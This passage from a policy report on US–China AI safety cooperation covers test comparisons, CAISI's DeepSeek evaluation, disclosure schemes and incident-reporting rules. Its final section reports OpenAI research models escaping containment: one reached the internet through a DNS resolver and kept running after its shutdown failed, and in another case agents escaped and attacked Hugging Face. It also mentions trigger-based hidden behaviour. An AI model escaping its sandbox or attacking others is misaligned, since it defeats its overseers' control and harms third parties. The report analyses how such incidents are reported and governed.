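or 3.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 6 points, so it runs from about −1 to 13. Because the interval includes zero, the results do not show a real difference. They do not show that the laboratories agree either, since a true gap of 10 points would also fit. If the true failure rates were 12% and 18%, each laboratory would need about 550 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

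Giving both laboratories the same 200 items can help, provided they record the result for each item. Suppose the 24 items that failed in the American laboratory also failed in the Chinese one, along with 12 others. The interval for the difference in failure rates then narrows to about 3 to 9 percentage points, which is enough to show a difference. Since the model and the items are identical, the engineers would look for the cause in the testing procedure, such as stricter scoring.

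The same problem affects real exercises. In the third exercise, the larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks per language, treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 21 percentage points. The tasks were translations of one another, so comparing the results task by task might show whether the difference is real.

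Larger samples do not correct a difference in procedure. Before anyone runs a test, the laboratories should agree in writing on:

1. The model, including its exact version, its standing instructions and any safeguards around it. The developer of a closed model has to promise not to change it during the test.
2. The settings. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's output is. On one set of hacking tasks, Seah and colleagues found that raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by about 39%, while the other model was much less sensitive.
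3. The tools and limits, including how much text the model may process. Doubling this limit in the hacking tests made almost no difference, but a more capable model might have used the extra allowance.
4. The items and their translations, with native speakers checking that a task still makes sense under local law.
5. The scoring rules, with examples of borderline cases. People should score a sample without seeing the automatic judge's verdict.
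6. The treatment of broken tasks. A laboratory that decides this after seeing the results could drop the inconvenient ones.
7. The number of items and attempts. On about half of the tasks in one hacking test, the models succeeded in some of their ten attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could easily mislead.
8. The main comparison, the size of difference that would matter, and who may publish the results and when.

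### Why China is absent, and what its laboratories publish

China had no equivalent institute when the network began, and admitting CnAISDA now would raise the problem of who represents China. The United States would also have to accept a rival in a forum it uses for its own purposes. In February 2026, CAISI promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and noted that the members' preliminary consensus on automated testing reflected many of its own efforts (CAISI 2026).

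China's absence weakens the network's safety tests in Chinese. In the second exercise, Australia reran the Mandarin tests and Canada judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A mainland laboratory could have shown where Chinese law or usage changes the right answer.

Several Chinese institutions test models and publish their results. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then used it to assess Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. Each area had a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk.

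No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The cyberattack finding is now out of date because it came nine months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The choice of risks to test is still useful to a negotiator, since a leading Chinese laboratory has tested for many of the dangers that concern its American counterparts.

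In September 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Asia Society calls the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The framework covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons. American national laboratories can test models under classified conditions, but Chinese technical institutes do not seem to have the working ties with security services that they would need to do the same. Even if both governments wanted to compare their most sensitive tests, China might not have a civilian laboratory that could take part.

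### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models on its own and published the results. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI used nine tests, covering cyberattack, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public tests of mathematics and science, but much worse on the two tests for which CAISI used unpublished problems.

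| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2), unpublished items | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench), unpublished items | 78% | 44% |

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. A model's chance of solving a task is *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

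One explanation for the pattern is that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on well-known public tests, or trained it on material that contained their answers. Another is that the unpublished tests measure skills the company had not focused on. CAISI's scores cannot show which explanation is correct.

CAISI's neutrality matters to any Chinese laboratory that might work with it. Its evaluation of DeepSeek met several of the conditions for a fair comparison. CAISI chose its set of tests before seeing the results and used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Some of its findings favoured DeepSeek, whose model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

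CAISI is harder to defend as neutral than its testing procedure. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies and enforces export controls against Chinese ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Asia Society writes that CAISI's expertise ties it to "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese companies, which makes it an awkward diplomatic partner.

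Others in Washington want to use such tests more aggressively. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's translation. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation described the report's list of threats as a way to lobby for suppressing China. A three-day deadline would also leave little time to repeat tests or let the developer point out a mistake.

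In a joint report published in November 2026, Republican chairmen argue that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This is possible, because a model could behave well until a prompt contains a particular word or subject. But the claim could never be refuted by a model passing more tests, and it applies equally to a closed American model that Chinese testers cannot examine.

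Because DeepSeek's weights are open, outsiders can check much of CAISI's work. A university in Singapore or Beijing could download the model and repeat the public tests. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench while its items are unpublished, but CAISI could let a laboratory in a third country run it and check the scores. Until then, CAISI's figures are good evidence that DeepSeek overstated how close it had come, but weaker evidence that the gap is exactly eight months.

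### Open models, closed models and the request for Mythos

CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without the company's permission because anyone may download an open-weight model. It ran the model on cloud computers it controlled. Chinese researchers can likewise test American open-weight models, and the Fudan University study of self-replication used one from Meta. But the most capable American models are closed, while MacCarthy and Schonander describe China's models as almost all open. American testers can therefore examine the best models that most Chinese companies release, but Chinese testers need consent to examine the best American models.

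Consent also affects the quality of a test. A laboratory that has a model's weights can keep the version unchanged, remove the safeguards and keep its questions secret. When it tests a closed model over the internet, its questions go to the developer's computers, and the developer can change the model or close the account. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to test this way whether an American company's model helps with biological weapons would have to show the company its questions.

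Open weights also make testing harder, because users can modify a model without the developer's knowledge, and a test of the original version does not show how dangerous altered versions could become. MacCarthy and Schonander think the US and Chinese governments should cooperate on this problem, but advise Washington against using the talks to press China to restrict its open models. If Chinese companies closed their models, CAISI could no longer test them without asking.

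The asymmetry became a diplomatic problem when Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it. Officials in Washington tend to see such requests as pressure to share sensitive technology, while officials in Beijing see American laboratories becoming part of the US security state.

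The Chinese argument is right about evaluation in general, but Mythos was an especially difficult case because a tester who can use it to find flaws in Chinese banking software can use it to find the same flaws in American banks' software. Anthropic could not have verified how a foreign institution used its access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but note that the idea has become "politically radioactive" in Washington.

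Claude Fable 5, a safer, public version of the model, had safeguards to block sensitive questions about cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic still withdrew it after the June export-control order, which Asia Society attributes to fears that adversaries could get around those safeguards.

Exchanging results could meet part of the Chinese request. A Chinese laboratory could send harmless test items to CAISI, which would run them on a closed American model and return the answers. The laboratory would have to trust CAISI to use the right model and report honestly. It could test this by also asking CAISI to run some items on an open-weight model, whose answers the laboratory could reproduce itself.

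### The June order and the planned exchange

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the US government a way to test closed models before release, but it made the results harder to share. National security agencies, working with CAISI, run a classified benchmark that measures skills such as finding software flaws and attacking critical infrastructure. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for 30 days of voluntary access.

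Asia Society explains that the benchmark is secret because a published threshold could reveal what the United States knows about cyber attack and defence. This reason is sensible, but the secrecy prevents foreign laboratories from adopting the American threshold or checking whether a model has crossed it. Some companies are uncomfortable with secret testing, and some policymakers fear that the voluntary scheme will become a licensing system. The scheme's focus on cyberattack also leaves out much of what other institutes test, such as deception or help with biological weapons.

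In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration's assessments are compulsory and focus on what a chatbot may say. Both governments therefore have some experience of testing models before release, and each could learn from the other's procedures without seeing the other's test items.

The change in policy hurt CAISI's public work. CAISI reportedly paused its publications only a month after the DeepSeek report, which had enough detail for critics to argue about its methods. Without such reports, outsiders cannot examine an American warning about a Chinese model, and Chinese officials have less reason to believe it.

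The Trump administration has since taken more interest in sharing methods. According to The Straits Times, the exchange Bessent wanted for the November dialogue was to cover testing advanced models before their release. This is close to the July proposal by MacCarthy and Schonander, who called exchanging testing protocols a key part of the dialogue. But as of late November, there was no public sign that the exchange had begun.

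The two governments could start with a trial that requires no concessions on model access. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, could test the same open-weight model on the same harmless items in English and Chinese. A Singaporean team could hold the items beforehand and rescore a sample of answers without knowing which laboratory they came from. CAISI would need advance permission to publish its part whatever the outcome. If the results differed, the item-by-item record would help the engineers find the cause before they compared tests on a more dangerous subject.

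## Making disclosures comparable across systems

A test shows how a model behaves, but usually only the developer can explain why it judged the model safe enough to release. Developers in the United States, China and Europe already disclose some of this reasoning under six main sets of rules and promises. Their documents are hard to compare because developers write them for different readers.

### Three audiences

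A developer can disclose information to the public, to its home regulator or to a foreign government. Anyone can read published information, including rivals and criminals. A home regulator can keep the information confidential and often has the power to ask follow-up questions. A foreign government may have the same safety concerns but also want the developer's technology.

The same disclosure practice can therefore transfer between political systems for one audience but not for another. Suppose American and Chinese developers test whether their models can break into a company's network. Both could publish what they tested and whether the models succeeded. Each could also give its own government samples of its model's attempts, but neither government would want the other to see those samples.

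At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies already promised to inform the public unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and to give more detail to "trusted actors", including their home governments (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The text does not specify who else counts as trusted or what they should receive, so a Chinese agency could hardly use this promise to obtain a report from OpenAI. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines these open questions.

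Developers do sometimes give a foreign government a great deal of information. Anthropic and OpenAI, both US companies, have signed the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025). Under the code, they give the office a full report on each of their most advanced models by the time they release it in the EU, and may redact only what their national security laws require. The companies want to sell in the EU, and EU law obliges officials to protect the companies' secrets.

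The United States and China have no such arrangement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the incident channel Washington proposed in September 2026 is meant for AI incidents that affect national security, not for routine disclosures about models.

### What the six schemes ask for

| | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Binding? | Who checks it |
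|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework with limits for severe risks and planned safeguards | The public; home governments and other "trusted actors" get more detail | No | No official body |
| Chinese industry commitments (2024, expanded 2025) | Safety practices, and each model's functions, limits and risks | The public and other interested parties | No | CAICT plans disclosure exercises and tests |
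| Hiroshima framework 2.0 (2026) | Answers to set questions about company practices | The public | No | The OECD checks eligibility and completeness, not accuracy |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A safety framework and a full report on each model | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the internal-use summaries | Yes | The state attorney general, who can sue |
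| China's filing system for generative AI | A safety assessment, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions | The Cyberspace Administration; the public sees a model name and filing number | Yes, for services that could influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration, which runs its own tests |

The Seoul and Chinese commitments look similar but differ on when a developer should stop. Seoul signatories promise to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those limits. The Chinese commitments began with the AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is the government-linked institute CAICT. CnAISDA expanded them in July 2025 to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. Under CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), companies commit to setting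 "realistic" risk baselines, but not to publishing them or halting a release that fails to meet them.

The G7's Hiroshima framework covers companies' general practices, so their answers may include little about any one model. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to answer every question and attest that their answers are true. The OECD publishes the answers in full and can remove a company from its list for giving false ones. Only organisations in eligible jurisdictions may take part, which in practice excludes Chinese developers.

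The EU code requires the most detail. A developer must justify its decision to release the model, describe how it ran and scored each relevant test, and supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which would be useful information for competitors. The Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to see how it uses these reports.

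The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it if the developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document or making a misleading statement about its safety practices. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

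China's filing system gives the regulator more power before release but gives the public less information. Providers had filed 796 generative AI services by 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the documents required under a May 2024 draft of the technical standard. The final version took effect in November 2025. Under the draft, a model had to refuse more than 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but developers did not have to try to trick it into answering. Developers had to pass their own tests, and officials then tested the model themselves. The authorities can take unfiled services offline, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

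### One form, filled in twice

A common form could include every subject that at least three of the six schemes cover in some way, which gives eight fields. SB 53's rule on redactions adds a ninth, because without it readers cannot tell whether a developer is keeping a result secret or never ran the test.

The table applies the form to two documents from September 2025: Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, read with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* about its R1 model. Both companies have released stronger models since.

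| Field | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek: R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and how it was built | Released September 2025; closed weights; training described in general terms | Released January 2025; open weights; training method described in detail |
| Uses and limits | Coding and computer tasks; a separate policy lists banned uses | Mathematics, coding and reasoning; poor at using tools and sometimes mixes languages |
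| Who is responsible for safety | A "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Empty |
| Dangers tested, and results | Help with weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI research; detailed results | Harmful answers and jailbreaks; "moderate" safety, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| When the developer would stop | Capability levels that require stronger protections before release | Empty |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse, and filters aimed at weapons questions | Training to refuse, and a filter on DeepSeek's own service |
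| Outside testing | Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version | Journal referees reviewed the paper; no outside test before release |
| Security of the weights | A named security standard; some details withheld | Not applicable after release |
| What is missing, and why | Empty | Empty |

DeepSeek's empty fields have several causes. Companies that sign the Chinese commitments agree to designate a safety leader but need not name that person publicly. No scheme that bound DeepSeek required it to publish a stopping point. It had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, and California's law had not yet taken effect. R1 would have fallen below the California threshold anyway. By a standard estimate, its base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly one-thirtieth of that threshold.

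The Chinese regulator knows more about DeepSeek's public chatbot than the form shows, because providers of such services must file information with it. But that information may not fill the gaps in the form, because the filing standard focuses on banned content.

Weight security no longer applies to R1 because anyone can download the model. It mattered before release, and under the EU code developers should protect even a future open model until they publish its weights. Disclosures about R1's safeguards should also state that the filter on DeepSeek's service does not come with the downloaded model.

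Anthropic's form gives more detail on safety but less on how the company built its model. Its entry on outside testing relies on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which records that outside testers shared early findings so that Anthropic could try to reproduce them. Neither company listed everything it had left out. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to explain redactions in their published documents, so Anthropic should now be able to fill in the field for omissions.

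The two entries on dangers are the hardest to compare, because "harmful answers" and "help with weapons" could describe either an easy test or a demanding one. A better form would list each danger separately, including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of human control. For each one, the developer would write "tested", "not tested" or "withheld", then give the test's name, the model version and the score. The form would exclude political content, as would a joint risk list.

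Such a form could be short enough to publish in English and Chinese. METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, has already issued a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, in English, French and Chinese. More sensitive material could go in an annex for the home regulator. Foreign governments would receive the public form and could ask about particular entries, but would have no right to see the annex.

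### How many promises developers have kept

The Seoul commitments provide the clearest count because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published policies, 10 of them from the 16 original signatories. METR (2025) adds that IBM and Samsung published similar documents. On a generous count that includes these two, 12 of the 16 signatories (75%) have published a framework. The other four are Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu.

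Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the original signatories (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers with the EU code. It named a safety framework for each of the five American companies but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. One company is too small a sample to show whether Chinese developers keep such promises less often than others, particularly since three non-Chinese signatories were also missing from METR's count.

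According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments in December 2024. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent (China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024)). In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. The commitments led to some reporting, but the companies wrote the accounts themselves and sent them to an alliance with an interest in showing success.

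The first round of the Hiroshima framework produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* summarises Brookings researchers' finding that most reports described governance in general terms and gave few numbers. Some companies wrote about one model and others about their whole business. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version when it launched in May 2026, according to the OECD (2026). They included the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, so the number of reports will be a poor measure of how much frontier developers disclose.

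Outsiders can see which companies have signed the EU code, but they can't see the companies' full reports. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Only the AI Office can judge the quality of the full reports, unless it publishes its findings.

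None of these counts measures whether companies followed the frameworks they published. A developer could publish a clear limit by the deadline and then release a model that exceeds that limit. This would now be illegal for a large developer in California. Elsewhere, a company that signed only a voluntary commitment would mainly risk embarrassment.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels on AI-generated content are easier to share because computers can read the same short record in any country. The Seoul commitments for companies already include helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images. In the EU, legal duties to mark some AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to mark it by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Google, Meta and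 OpenAI among them, along with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, which signed the part for organisations that use generative AI.

China has required AI-generated content to carry both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. The hidden label, stored in the file's metadata, gives the content's AI status, a code for the service that made it and a reference number. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that the Cyberspace Administration has targeted missing labels of both kinds in its enforcement.

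Many Western companies use C2PA, an open standard that attaches a digitally signed history to a file. One image can carry both a C2PA history and the Chinese record, but a tool should write the Chinese record first and then sign the result, because C2PA's signature is tied to the contents of the file. If a Chinese platform later adds its own code, as the rules may require, the signature no longer matches. The platform would have to sign the changed file again and keep the earlier history attached.

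EU and Chinese disclosure rules differ more in purpose than in format. The EU rules are meant mainly to keep people from mistaking AI content for something real. The Chinese rules serve that purpose too, but they also help the authorities trace content and control what spreads online. For example, a reference number combined with a company's user records could identify the person who made a satirical picture of an official.

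The two systems could recognise each other's statements that a file is AI-generated without sharing records of who requested it. A visible label would inform the public in both countries, while the reference number would be useful only to the home regulator. Because a screenshot removes most metadata, a missing label is only weak evidence that a human made the content.

### Does disclosure reward good writing?

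Critics can reasonably object that unverified disclosure rewards the company with the best writers. A developer with weak safeguards could copy a good template, while one that has strong safeguards but publishes little in English would look careless. The Hiroshima framework is especially open to this problem because the OECD displays the names and logos of companies whose answers it has not verified.

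Companies may still hide information when disclosure is compulsory. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that Chinese companies could train on prohibited data and conceal it from the regulator. A standard form makes omissions easier to spot, but it does not show whether an answer is false.

Outside audits are one remedy. If the company gives access, an auditor can inspect test records and ask staff whether they followed the release procedure. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but this does not require independence from the government. A Chinese state laboratory could be independent of DeepSeek and still be unable to publish a finding that embarrassed Beijing.

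An audit does not always need independent courts or a free press in the developer's own country. *Nature*'s referees asked for more information before the journal published the R1 paper, and DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety. The journal could have refused to publish if DeepSeek had not cooperated. However, referees do not inspect a company's records, and a full audit would require someone to enforce the auditor's access and right to report. A contract with an auditor in a third country could provide some of that enforcement, if Chinese secrecy rules allowed the company to sign it.

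Checking disclosures against independent tests depends even less on the courts and press in the developer's country. If the model has open weights, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did when CAISI challenged the company's figures, the tester only needs to be in a country that allows it to publish the results. But a test of the finished model cannot show whether managers ignored a warning before release. Technical methods for proving claims about training or computer use may eventually help with other parts of the form.

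Whistleblowers can reveal what managers ignored, but they need the most legal protection. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can act on it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This protection has little value unless courts are willing to rule against powerful companies.

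The EU code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as a sign of a healthy company culture, which is weaker than an enforceable right. In China, an employee could still help by telling a regulator that a company had faked its filing, since the regulator wants to know. But if the government itself preferred to keep a danger quiet, the employee would need a court independent of the government for protection and a free press to make the warning public. Silence from staff is therefore weaker evidence that a developer's disclosures are true in China than in California.

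## Reporting and pooling AI incidents

Governments also need reports of AI incidents, because a lack of news is hard to interpret. Learning from these reports takes weeks or months, so urgent alerts between governments, which have to arrive within hours, need a separate channel.

### From an event to a lesson

It takes eight steps to turn one laboratory's mistake into a lesson for others:

1. Define an incident. The main choice is whether to include near misses.
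2. Set a severity threshold. If it is too low, trivial reports bury the important ones, and if it is too high, nobody hears about the warning signs.
3. Name the reporter and the recipient. A developer knows how its model works, but a hospital or bank that uses the model sees the damage. Contracts often keep each from seeing the other's data, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, so both may have to report.
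4. Set a deadline, and say whether the clock starts when the event happens, when a monitor flags it or when staff understand it.
5. Remove sensitive details, such as personal data, trade secrets and working methods of attack.
6. Classify the event by type of system, cause, harm and what stopped it.
7. Pool the report with others, and link reports that describe the same event.
8. Return the lessons to the people who reported. If they never hear back, they have little reason to keep reporting.

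Two governments can carry out the first five steps under their own laws. The sixth step requires common categories, and the seventh requires an agreed place to send reports.

### Definitions and deadlines

The EU, California and China already have binding rules, and the OECD offers a voluntary format.

| | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | The system's provider, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
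| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk leads to similar harms or to a serious cybersecurity breach | The model's developer, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", as explained below | The frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
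| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Harm to networks, systems or data that officials would grade "relatively major" or worse | The network's operator, usually to the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours; 2 for central government bodies; 1 for critical infrastructure |
| OECD common reporting framework | An event in which AI leads to harm, or a "hazard" that could plausibly do so | Voluntary | None |

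SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are loss of control of a model and tampering with or theft of its weights, but only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This counts even if it causes no harm.

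The Chinese measures, in force since November 2025, cover network incidents rather than AI incidents. An incident is "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. If a chatbot helped someone make a poison, the incident would not meet this definition, because it would not damage a network. A separate rule requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

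Chinese and EU reporting deadlines differ more than they need to if the aim is to learn from incidents. China sets its deadlines for first reports in hours because its measures are designed for emergencies. Both China and the EU let companies file an incomplete first report and add to it later. Under the EU code, a developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then files a final report within 60 days. A Chinese operator has 30 days to file its final report after dealing with the incident. The final reports are the ones worth pooling because they explain causes, and their deadlines are close enough to make that possible.

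Agreeing on what counts as an incident is a bigger obstacle. When The Future Society brought together 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025, participants disagreed about whether to include near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended, and gradual harms such as job losses. One recommendation was to define incidents broadly but require reports only of severe ones, with voluntary channels for reporting the rest.

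The OECD framework, published in February 2025, is the best starting point for a common format. Its 29 criteria include the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. A government can use them without changing who must report. China is not an OECD member and might prefer to adopt the same criteria under another name.

### A separate route for near misses

Near misses have the same causes as accidents and usually happen more often, so they offer a way to learn without the harm of an accident. But they are hard to define in law. If an agent tries a password and fails, engineers might disagree about whether that was a near miss or normal testing.

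The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which most leading American developers belong, recommends a voluntary approach. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that officials often confuse. In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continually exchange what they know, often before anything has gone wrong. Formal reporting means notifying an authority after an event crosses a set threshold, usually because the law requires it. Response means stopping the incident and repairing the damage.

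A developer shares information when it tells other developers that its agent guessed passwords in a test. If the agent later breaks into a bank, the developer responds by disconnecting it and reports the incident by notifying a regulator. The regulator may have no staff who can help with the response, so a duty to report incidents does not ensure the ability to respond to them.

The Forum argues that near misses belong mainly in the first activity. It says that serious cases would be harder to spot if the law required a report of every anomaly, and that companies would tell one another less if sharing a weakness could trigger a legal duty to report it. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because a wider duty would fall on them. But Wei and Heim, who studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States, reach a similar view about incentives. They find that systems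 for learning and systems for punishing past harm need opposite designs, and that few systems manage both, so they propose building separate ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme shows how narrow voluntary sharing can be. Since March 2025, six member companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have exchanged information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. No Chinese developer is a member, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements but does not describe them.

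Individual companies' promises vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind, only an aim to tell governments if a model posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further in September 2026. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and the company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

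### The September escape at OpenAI

OpenAI's new policy had its first serious test within days. On Sunday 20 September 2026, a research model that was supposed to have no internet connection gained limited access while OpenAI was testing it on an information-search task. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

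Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused its most capable models until 1 October.

The published accounts describe no injury, stolen data or damaged system, which largely decides how each set of rules would treat the event.

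| | Does the event count? | Recipient and deadline if it did | What a foreign government would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No; the model was not a high-risk system on the market and caused no listed harm | A national market surveillance authority, by 5 October | Nothing automatically |
| EU code of practice | Probably not, unless the AI Office saw a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office, by 25 September | Nothing automatically |
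| SB 53 | Probably not | California's Office of Emergency Services, by 5 October | Nothing directly; anonymised annual summaries begin in 2027 |
| China's measures, had it happened at a Chinese company | No; the damage was too small | The provincial cyberspace office, within 4 hours of discovery | Nothing automatically |
| OECD framework | Yes, as a hazard | No required recipient or deadline | Anything the company chose to submit for publication |
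| OpenAI's own policy | Yes | The public, by 28 September if the case was simple | The same as any other reader |

Of the European rules, the code of practice is the one under which the duty to report is least clear. Its examples of a serious cybersecurity breach are cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights. Sending questions to a public chatbot seems milder than either, and it is debatable whether the duty covers a model that the company has not released. If the duty did apply, OpenAI Ireland Limited would have had to file the report, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes it responsible under the EU code. A separate American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible in California. OpenAI's own staff decide first whether an event meets the legal criteria, so a regulator may never hear about a borderline case.

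In California, only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply. The model got around a control, but using an open route is not necessarily deception, and a few questions to a chatbot hardly demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. California had already said that even a much larger incident did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In that incident, in July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

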